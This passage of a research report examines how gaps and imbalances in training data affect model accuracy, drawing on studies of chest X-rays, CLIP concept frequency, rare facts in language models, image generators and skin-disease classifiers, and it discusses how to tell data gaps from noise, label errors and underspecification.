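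Accuracy on older patients in MIMIC-CXR was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. In HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

Although the fine-tuning data had no older patients, they were not a blindspot, because the network had learned its representations partly from X-rays of them. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on 33,237 X-rays from the same dataset. About 56% of the dataset's images show people over 60, so roughly 18,600 of those X-rays did too.

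Alloula and colleagues also trained models from scratch, so that a group with a 0% share had no examples at any stage. The loss then changed about ten times as steeply with a group's share as it did when they fine-tuned only the last layer. This may also help explain why Larrazabal and colleagues found a clearer effect of sex, since they trained the whole network and it had been pretrained on ordinary photos rather than X-rays.

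The loss also changed about twice as fast between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100% as it did over the full range. In both of these ranges, one of the two groups is nearly missing from the training data.

### Three explanations that don't hold everywhere

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups depend more than others on their share of the data:

- The group was rare in the data for the first round of training.
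- The model did badly on the group after that first round.
- Positive cases are much rarer or more common in the group, so changing its share also changes how common each label is.

None of these explanations predicted the slopes in all three real datasets. In HAM10000, the correlations with the change in loss were all close to 0. In Civil_comments, the correlation was 0.93 for the model's earlier accuracy on a group and −0.95 for the imbalance between labels. Earlier accuracy also had a moderate correlation of 0.52 in MIMIC-CXR. Earlier accuracy and label imbalance could therefore still be part of the cause in some datasets.

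### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model represents the two groups differently. They call this the latent separation hypothesis, after the latent space, another name for the space of representations. If a network represents X-rays of women and men in the same way, a last layer trained on men will work equally well for women. If it represents side and front views differently, a last layer trained only on front views has not learned to recognize fluid in side views.

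They compare only inputs with the same label, since sick and healthy patients should have different representations. They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Suppose representations fall into three bins, with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% for women and 40%, 30% and 30% for men. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (10 + 0 + 10)/2 = 10%. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap.

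Their theorem compares two models with the same fixed representation and different last layers, tested on the same data. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group g

|accuracy₁(g) − accuracy₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁ − accuracy₂|

where accuracy₁ and accuracy₂ are the two models' overall balanced accuracies. If ε is 3% and the overall accuracies are 90% and 89.5%, accuracy on a group can differ by at most 6.5 points.

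For a given label, a last layer classifies an example correctly whenever its representation falls in a certain region. The probability of falling in any region differs by at most ε between one group and both groups together. Each model's accuracy on a group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies on that group differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

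Alloula and colleagues assume that the two fine-tuning sets differ only in the groups' shares, with labels equally common overall and within each group. The inequality depends on overall accuracy staying nearly constant as the shares change, not on how the last layers were trained. When they checked this, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across fine-tuning runs was 0.2 points or less in the three real datasets and 1.6 points in MNIST.

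The theorem guarantees that the share has little effect when separation is small, but not that it has a large effect when separation is large. The limit is also loose. For most groups outside HAM10000, Alloula and colleagues calculated limits of up to 25 points, while no average slope with last-layer fine-tuning was above 2 points.

Their calculated limits are not strict guarantees either, because they measured the distance along one dimension of the representation at a time and averaged the results, which can miss differences in how the dimensions combine. For example, two features might always be both high or both low in one group, while exactly one of them is high in the other group. Each feature can then have the same distribution in both groups, even though the groups don't overlap at all.

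### Evidence for the hypothesis

The clearest example is a model that tells odd from even digits in coloured MNIST. It can ignore colour but has to represent the digits' shapes. The distance between digits below 5 and the other digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. Accuracy on digits below 5, or on the others, fell sharply as that group's share approached 0%, while the shares of red and green digits hardly affected accuracy. The three usual explanations could not have predicted this difference, because both ways of splitting the data gave groups with equal shares, equal initial accuracy and equally common labels.

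In each of the three real datasets, groups with more separated representations had significantly steeper slopes. Differences in how the image was made, such as the angle of an X-ray, generally separated groups more than demographic differences did. However, Alloula and colleagues tested only 11 ways of splitting MIMIC-CXR, six of splitting Civil_comments and five of splitting HAM10000, so each correlation is based on few data points.

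The correlation also held outside the theorem's setting, both in fully fine-tuned networks and in models trained from scratch. It apparently held after fine-tuning because the separation between groups barely changed. The hypothesis is less useful for planning when developers train from scratch, because they need a trained model before they can measure the separation.

A correlation could arise because some other property of the groups affects both separation and slope. To test for cause and effect, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty during the first round of training that pushed the average representations of side and front views together. They then measured five pairs of groups in MIMIC-CXR that had been well separated:

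| Training | Distance between groups | Overall accuracy | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.995 | 79.4% | 1.0 points |
| With the penalty | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.0 points |

The slope disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. Alloula and colleagues call the result preliminary. The penalty also made the model worse overall, and a model that has lost useful features may respond less to any change in its data. The theorem doesn't explain the result either, because a distance of 0.87 allows accuracy to change by any amount.

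The experiments covered only tasks with two labels and compared only two groups at a time, although the theorem extends to more groups if ε is the largest distance between any two of them. Broad groups can also hide differences within them. The share of white patients had almost no effect on the MIMIC-CXR model, but all other patients formed a single group, so the experiment can't show whether the share of any one ethnic group among them matters.

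### When equal shares are best

Whether to balance a dataset depends partly on the goal, and balance doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained networks on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men of similar ages. Over 50 trained models, balanced accuracy averaged 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. Standard clinical scores showed no clear difference in disease severity between the two groups. Narrowing the accuracy gap might require training on more men than women, if more scans of men would help at all.

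Equal shares are also not generally best for overall accuracy. If all groups have the same exponent p in the scaling law, the share that minimises overall error is

best share of group g = (β_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / (the sum of the same quantity over all groups)

where β_g is the group's share of the deployment distribution. If night scenes make up 10% of deployment, p is 0.5 and σ is the same by day and by night, the best share of night images is about 19%. If σ² is four times as large at night, it is about 37%. A smaller group that is no harder to learn should therefore have more than its share of deployment but less than half of the training data.

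The training data doesn't need to match this optimum exactly. In CIFAR-4, where Rolf and colleagues set animals to be 10% of the population, overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. Accuracy on each group could change considerably within that range, so a developer can often improve accuracy on the weaker group with little increase in overall error.

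These results assume that the developer can replace examples from one group with examples from another. If only 100 night images exist, the developer can balance the pedestrian detector's dataset by discarding all but 100 daytime images. By the scaling law in the earlier example, this raises the error at night from 23% to about 29%, because the daytime images had also been reducing that error.

Measuring how strongly a model separates groups may help a developer decide which ones to balance when collecting more data. Alloula and colleagues tested this on CheXagent, which was pre-trained on over a million images. The model separated X-rays more by how they were taken than by the patients' sex or ethnicity. As the hypothesis predicted, training on equal shares of side and front views instead of only one view raised average accuracy across the two groups by more than 2 points, while balancing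 by sex or race made little difference.

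## Gaps in the training data of large language and image models

Developers train image models on collections of about 400 million images from the web, and they train large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, on much of the web's text. Many of the blindspots in smaller datasets disappear at this scale. For example, a driving dataset of 10,000 images can easily lack snow, but 400 million web images will contain plenty of it. The remaining blindspots are hard to prove, and scarcity becomes the more common problem, because the web has millions of pages about some subjects and a handful about others.

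### Why absence is hard to establish

Showing that a subject is a blindspot requires searching all the training data and finding no example of it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched public text collections for the documents behind trivia questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Indexing the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Of the 300 matching documents they read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

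The researchers trusted counts of zero even less, and discarded every question without a matching document because the software had probably misidentified a name. OpenAI had not published the training data for its language model GPT-3, so the researchers could only estimate the counts for that model from another collection.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched public collections of captioned images for 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish, aircraft and food. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate tagging model also found it in the picture. They then measured how accurately CLIP models recognised the concepts. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and it classifies a new image by choosing the class name that fits best. These are the results for one CLIP design, ViT-B-16:

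| Training data | No examples counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million images) | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

In the three smaller collections, accuracy was clearly lower for concepts with a count of zero than for those with 1 to 10 examples. In LAION-400M, accuracy was about the same for both groups. The collection may well contain images of the zero-count concepts that the count missed, since Udandarao and colleagues set the tagger to avoid false matches even though this meant missing some real ones. The model may also have learned enough from related images. The counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so at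 this scale it is often impossible to say whether a concept is a blindspot or a weakspot.

Scarcity is easier to document. More than two thirds of the concepts appeared almost negligibly often relative to the size of the collections. Mostly the same concepts were rare in every collection, with correlations between collections of 0.63 to 0.97. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five text collections. Adding another general web collection will therefore mostly add examples of subjects that are already common.

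### How accuracy grows with frequency

In each row of the table, accuracy tends to rise by several points whenever the number of examples grows tenfold. Udandarao and colleagues found this pattern in ten CLIP models and also, using scores for image quality, in 24 image generators. They describe it as log-linear:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 6 points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept takes 900 more images and gains 6 points. The next 6 points take another 9,000 images.

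Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because some of the many training images of those concepts resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and studied a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but the log-linear pattern remained.

They also built a test set from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison got 75.5% right on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The best model on the rare concepts got 71.9% on them and 83.4% on ImageNet, so better models had a smaller gap. Some of the gap may not come from rarity, because telling similar species apart is hard even with many examples.

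Kandpal and colleagues found a similar relationship for facts. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

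To create blindspots on purpose, they then trained a smaller language model on web text, removed every document they had matched to a sample of questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally matched many documents, but hardly changed on those that had matched only a few. The first model had already done badly on these rare facts, so for them a weakspot was about as bad as a blindspot.

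### Rare facts in newer models

BLOOM and the CLIP models are several generations old. According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), leading language models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so researchers need obscure facts to tell the models apart.

Leading models still have trouble with such facts. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had three language models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models in English and Chinese, and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. The software found support for 74–88% of GPT-5's claims about well-known subjects and 50–63% of its claims about obscure ones. The researchers defined obscurity by Wikipedia page views, which only roughly indicate how often a subject appears in training data.

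Wikipedia also covers obscure subjects in less detail, so a true claim about them is more likely to lack support. *LLMpedia* (2026) separates false claims from unverifiable ones in articles written by the smaller model GPT-5-mini. The model's claims about more obscure subjects were more often unverifiable, but not more often demonstrably false. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of the claims were true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. For subjects without one but with usable evidence elsewhere on the web, the figures were 57.6%, 0.6% and 41.8%.

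A model may also fail to produce a rare fact that it has learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall with four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at that club.

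GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking" (working through intermediate steps before answering) they failed to recall 25–33%. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. With thinking, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each test or question for popular facts, and an 80% chance for rare ones. Then 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones would count as stored, but only 66% and 41% would count as known. The same 10-point drop would produce a small measured difference in storage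 and a large one in recall.

All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. The results therefore concern weakspots and provide little evidence about facts that barely appear on the web.

### A threshold below which models learn almost nothing

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found cases where additional examples don't help at all until their share of the data passes a threshold, whereas the log-linear pattern suggests that each one helps a little.

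Researchers generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The details were random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. The researchers mixed the biographies with web text and trained language models from scratch on 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required the exact answer.

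| Model size | Number of biographies | Biographies' share of training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | 10–25% | Near zero |
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | Above 30% | Rises steadily with the share |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 10–30% | Near zero |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 40% | 80% |

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero.

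Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the average loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the training text and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Using one more bit of capacity on the biographies lowers the average loss by r × p. Using it on web text lowers the average loss by (1 − r) × v(M), where M is the model's capacity and v(M) is the benefit of one more bit for a model that has already used all its capacity on web text. The biographies become worth learning only when

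r × p > (1 − r) × v(M)

The benefit v(M) shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in the web text. If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size, with exponent α, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Gu and colleagues tested this formula with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and obtained 1.152 from the thresholds they observed. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts roughly 14 to 19 times as rare.

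The explanation also predicts that discarding some of the biographies can help, because each remaining one then appears more often. In a test with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping half of the biographies, with no change in their total share of the text, raised accuracy from near zero to 37%. Keeping 62.5% left each one too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero.

A 20% share would be ample for most groups in the chest X-ray experiments, where X-rays of different women have a lot in common and a network can learn from one how to read another. Here the 20% is divided among 320,000 people whose details have nothing in common, so each person accounts for about one part in 1.6 million of the training text. The number of examples a model needs therefore depends on what else is in the data, how large the model is and how much the examples share.

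The change is abrupt partly because every biography in the main experiments is equally frequent, so all of them cross the threshold together. Facts on the web vary in frequency, so average accuracy could rise gradually even if each fact has its own threshold. Gu and colleagues found some support for this in three families of public language models, where larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. Their own models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the thresholds in the table don't apply to current leading models.

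### Concepts that image generators leave out

Image generators can fail to draw things that their training data contains. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures "conceptual blindspots". In this report, they count as weakspots only if the training data had too few examples.

They took 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, a web collection that developers used to train all four of the generators in the study. Each generator produced a new image from each caption. Bohacek and colleagues then compared the real and generated images with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image as a combination of a few concepts from a long list. Theirs had learned 32,000 concepts without anyone naming them in advance. For each concept k they calculated

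δ(k) = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a concept is equally strong in both sets, δ is 0.5. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires its average strength to be at least 2.2 lower in the generated images, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. One generator, Kandinsky, left out pans that the other three drew correctly.

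Rare concepts tended to differ more between real and generated images, which is consistent with scarcity causing the differences. However, the researchers measured rarity in their sample of 10,000 images, which they acknowledge may be too small to capture the rarest concepts. Scarcity also can't explain every failure, since plain white areas on documents are presumably common on the web, yet all four generators failed to reproduce them. The values of δ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those for its successor, version 2.1, but only 0.41 and 0.46 with those for the other two generators. Since all four learned from the same collection, some of these differences probably come from their design or training.

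### Languages with less text

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts languages with little text as rare material, along with obscure people and places. Braslavski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models wrote more accurate biographies in languages with more resources. In one of these studies, the models also wrote better text about people from the West, whatever the language. Part of the gap between languages may come from the evaluation, because fact-checking software extracts claims less accurately in languages with few resources and has fewer sources to check them against.

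A subject can be common in one language and scarce in another. In the data that Braslavski and colleagues collected, 7,347 car models had an English Wikipedia page and 848 had a Chinese one. For natural disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16. Because training data can contain a fact and a language but few examples of the two together, a model can learn both without being able to state the fact in that language.

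Safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, uses much less data than pre-training and can have gaps of its own. If nearly all of its examples are in English, a dangerous request in Swahili may fall in a blindspot of the safety data, even though the model learned to understand and answer requests in Swahili during pre-training. Whether the model refuses anyway depends on how far the safety training in English carries over.

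### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

Even the best current models fail at some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are 136 originals and three close variants of each. People got 90.8% of the originals right.

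On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Small error rates lower this figure quickly, since a model that is right 99% of the time on independent attempts gets all 16 right only about 85% of the time.

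The failures don't show that training data was missing. Kelly and colleagues did not examine any training data, and other causes could explain many of the errors. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group of four question variants, it usually got only one wrong. We would expect a model that lacked examples of a whole skill to get several wrong.

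Some of the results are more consistent with a data gap. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Gaps common to many web collections could cause this, but so could an unusually confusing picture. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different. The familiar version of a puzzle is presumably much more common in training data than any altered version, so these errors resemble the shortcut that made networks misclassify waterbirds on land.

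The benchmark also can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong.

### Success on inputs that are probably new

Results on the same benchmark are evidence that models can handle inputs they have not seen. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for it in mid-2026 and made most of the pictures with an image generator, so the models are unlikely to have trained on those exact scenes. The best models still answered nearly all the questions correctly, though the scenes were new only in how they arranged familiar objects.

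Mathematics provides a stronger case. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A new proof can't have been in the training data, although the definitions and many of the techniques could have been. Calderon and colleagues also found a few facts that models apparently hadn't stored but could get right with thinking, perhaps by combining other facts.

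These successes are compatible with the results on rare facts. Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts one at a time and did not study new combinations of them. Gu and colleagues used random biographies, so nothing else in the training data could help a model work out where an imaginary person was born. A model can count mugs in a new picture by applying what it learned from other pictures, and it can build a new proof from known theorems. A missing example does the most harm when the right answer does not follow from anything else the model has learned.

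## Telling a data gap from other causes of failure in deployed systems

The pedestrian detector in the running example might miss a quarter of the people on streets that face a low sun. Its developers could suspect a weakspot and pay for thousands more pictures taken at sunset. They would waste the money if glare had erased those people from the camera's images, because more examples can't train a model to detect people the camera didn't record.

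Low accuracy on a group is a reason to look for a data gap, but at least five other causes can produce it:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard or noisy inputs | The input doesn't contain enough information to settle the label | Other models and human experts fail on the same inputs, and more examples don't help |
| Wrong labels | The group's training labels, test labels or both contain errors | The error rate changes after someone checks the labels by a better method |
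| A changed relation between input and label | The right label in deployment differs from the right label in training | The model fails even on inputs that closely resemble its training examples |
| A sensor or design limit | The sensor misses a detail, or another part of the system mishandles the model's output | People can't find the detail in the sensor data, or the system still fails when engineers give it the right prediction |
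| Underspecification | Training can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere | Retraining with a new random seed changes which inputs the model gets wrong |

Noise can cause larger errors for one group than another even when every measurement is equally noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains why this happens in linear models. Noise in an input flattens the fitted line and pulls predictions towards the population's average, so the errors tend to be largest for groups far from that average.

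Wrong labels can make a good model look bad. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, give the example of software that extracts labels from doctors' reports. A report on a follow-up scan may not mention a disease that the doctor already knew about, so the software labels the scan as healthy. When a model detects the disease, its correct answer is counted as a false positive.

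### Models that differ only in their random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. They test for this by training several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and comparing them on inputs unlike the training data.

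Comparing retrained models can separate underspecification from a misleading pattern in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. We expect retrained models to share this flaw because the spurious correlation is in the data, whereas underspecified models fail differently from one another.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test images but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images. Pre-training a larger model on 300 million images didn't remove this pattern. The seed also affected how well eye disease screening models worked on images from a new type of camera,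 and how well skin disease models worked on different skin types.

Underspecification and data gaps overlap. The new camera, for example, was a blindspot, like snow for the toy detector. If results change with the seed, examples may be missing, or the existing examples may allow several solutions. Large, repeatable differences between seeds show that the difficulty of the inputs isn't the whole explanation, because some models handle the same inputs better. Small differences are harder to interpret, because models that start from the same pre-trained weights may make the same mistakes.

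Researchers can also compare models of different quality. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports on work at MIT in which Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them in another. They searched for groups of new inputs on which the best models from the first setting did worst. Such groups made up between 6% and 75% of the new data. If the inputs were just difficult, better models should still do at least as well on them as worse models. A reversal of that order suggests that the better models relied on something that stopped being true, such as a mark that only one hospital puts on its X-rays. The researchers set aside the inputs that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing difficult inputs with reversals. A search through this many inputs can find reversals by chance,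 so a developer should check them with models that weren't used in the search.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into three parts. The main prediction for an input is the one that most copies of a model would make if each were trained on a new random dataset of the same size. The optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from that input.

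- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the error of the main prediction relative to the optimal one.
- Variance is how much the individual models differ from the main prediction.

With squared error, the three parts simply add up:

group error = noise + bias + variance

When a prediction is either right or wrong, variance can also reduce error. Suppose ten detectors process an image in which a pedestrian is plainly visible, so there is no noise. If seven find the pedestrian, the main prediction is right. Bias is 0, variance is 0.3 and the error rate is 30%. If only three find the pedestrian, the main prediction is wrong and bias is 1. Variance is still 0.3, but it now lowers the error rate to 1 − 0.3, or 70%, because the three detectors that differ from the main prediction are right.

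More examples of the same kind reduce variance. They don't reduce noise, and they can't remove the bias of a model that is too simple to fit the group. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate how a group's error falls as its number of training examples n grows:

error ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ

This learning curve resembles Rolf and colleagues' scaling law without its term for data from other groups. The floor δ consists of noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

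Suppose the pedestrian detector has a 26% error rate both at night and in low sun, with 100 training images of each. The developers add more images of each kind, keep the rest of the data fixed and retrain:

| Training images of the kind | Error at night | Error in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 26% |
| 400 | 16% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 11% | 23% |
| Estimated floor | 6% | 22% |

At night, the first fourfold increase lowers the error by 10 points and the second by 5. If the gains keep halving, all further increases together will lower it by another 5 points (2.5 + 1.25 + …), to a floor of 6%. The same calculation for low sun gives 22%. Having too few examples caused most of the original error at night, but at most 4 of the 26 points in low sun.

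The curve doesn't show whether the remaining error in low sun is bias or noise. If a larger network lowers the floor from 22% to 10%, at least 12 points were bias, because noise doesn't depend on the model. If a second sensor lowers it further, the camera images lacked information that the new sensor supplies.

The developers also need to vary the minority's share of the data, not just the size of the whole dataset. In the earlier example of a model with a single number θ, the minority's error was entirely bias, and it depended on that share rather than on the amount of data. So if the error stays flat as the whole dataset grows, a weakspot could still be the cause.

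### Learning curves on real data

Chen and colleagues applied their method to census records of 32,561 people. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this kind of gap by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

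Some of the rest may come from missing information about each person. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could help, but data on more people would not.

A group's size was also a poor guide to its error. In predictions of intensive care deaths from clinical notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though white patients made up 71%. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the researchers estimated that collecting more examples for the less represented gender of author might remove the gap in error.

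These models were simpler than deep networks, but the method needs only repeated training. Its weakness is that the floor is hard to estimate, because the shrinking term tends to dominate the curve at practical sample sizes. Estimating noise also requires assumptions about the data.

A learning curve needs the same test set at every point, so comparing results across studies of different sizes can't replace one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early signs, and found that studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. The studies tested on different patients, and the larger ones were closer to real clinical conditions, so this trend doesn't mean that extra data hurt the models.

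It also needs the training data and the means to retrain the model. People outside the company that built a deployed system usually have neither, so they have to rely on less direct evidence.

### Skin disease on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset from 656 photos of skin lesions at Stanford clinics, with a biopsy to confirm each diagnosis. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), they used it to test three models that distinguish cancers from harmless lesions. They compared 208 images of light skin with 207 of dark skin, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for the lightest skin to VI for the darkest. They matched the two sets on the number of cancers and on patients' age and sex. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

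| Model | All diseases: light / dark | Common diseases: light / dark | After fine-tuning on DDI: light / dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | Not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.77 |

All three models did worse on dark skin. DeepDerm and HAM10000 were trained mostly on data from white patients, and ModelDerm on data from white and Asian patients, so a shortage of dark skin in the training data is an obvious possible cause, though not the only one.

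Rare diseases explain part of the performance gap between light and dark skin. In the DDI images, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues excluded rare diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, but the other two models' gaps shrank only slightly. These estimates are imprecise because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained.

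Photo quality is an unlikely cause, because dermatologists' quality ratings didn't differ significantly between light and dark skin. Wrong training labels are a more likely cause, because many datasets take their labels from dermatologists who look only at photos. On the common diseases in DDI, three dermatologists voting together recognised 93% of the cancers on light skin but 62% of those on dark skin. Wrong cancer labels can't easily explain the HAM10000 model's gap, though, because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in its training data.

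Fine-tuning the two available models on DDI images closed the gap, and both then did better on dark skin than the dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.62. The photos of dark skin must therefore contain information that the original models didn't use, so noise can't explain all of those models' errors.

That result fits a data gap, but it doesn't establish that a lack of dark skin images caused the failure. The new images also included rare diseases, had biopsy-based labels and came from Stanford's cameras. The HAM10000 model had been trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, so ordinary clinical photos were also a blindspot for it. To isolate the effect of skin tone, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on images of light skin only and another on the same number of images from both groups, with the same mix of diseases.

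*Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (Aggarwal, 2021) tried to separate the effect of the number of training examples from the difficulty of diagnosing darker skin. It compared a model trained on 150 images of lighter skin with one trained on 150 images of darker skin, and the second did worse. But each model was tested on only 30 images. The first found 60% of melanomas and the second 53%, a difference of one melanoma out of 15. Both models also performed close to chance, so the experiment can't show that darker skin is harder to diagnose.

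### When the missing examples are diseases

A skin model's training data can have gaps in the diseases it covers as well as in skin tones. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, describes a 2019 competition in which the best model's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on more varied images. Diagnoses with no training examples were especially difficult.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) traced one such drop in more detail in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. Their model was trained on 41,290 cases, none of them from Stanford, and tested on Stanford patients. They counted a prediction as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. Infections were more common at Stanford than in the training data, and conditions such as acne and psoriasis were less common.

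They then drew a sample of Stanford cases with the same mix of conditions as the training data:

| Stanford cases | Model, original mix | Model, training mix | Dermatologists, original mix | Dermatologists, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos by clinicians | 73.6% | 83.6% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Photos by patients | 70.7% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% |

The model improved by 8 to 10 points but the dermatologists' performance hardly changed, so the sample wasn't simply easier. The mix of diseases had caused much of the model's difficulty.

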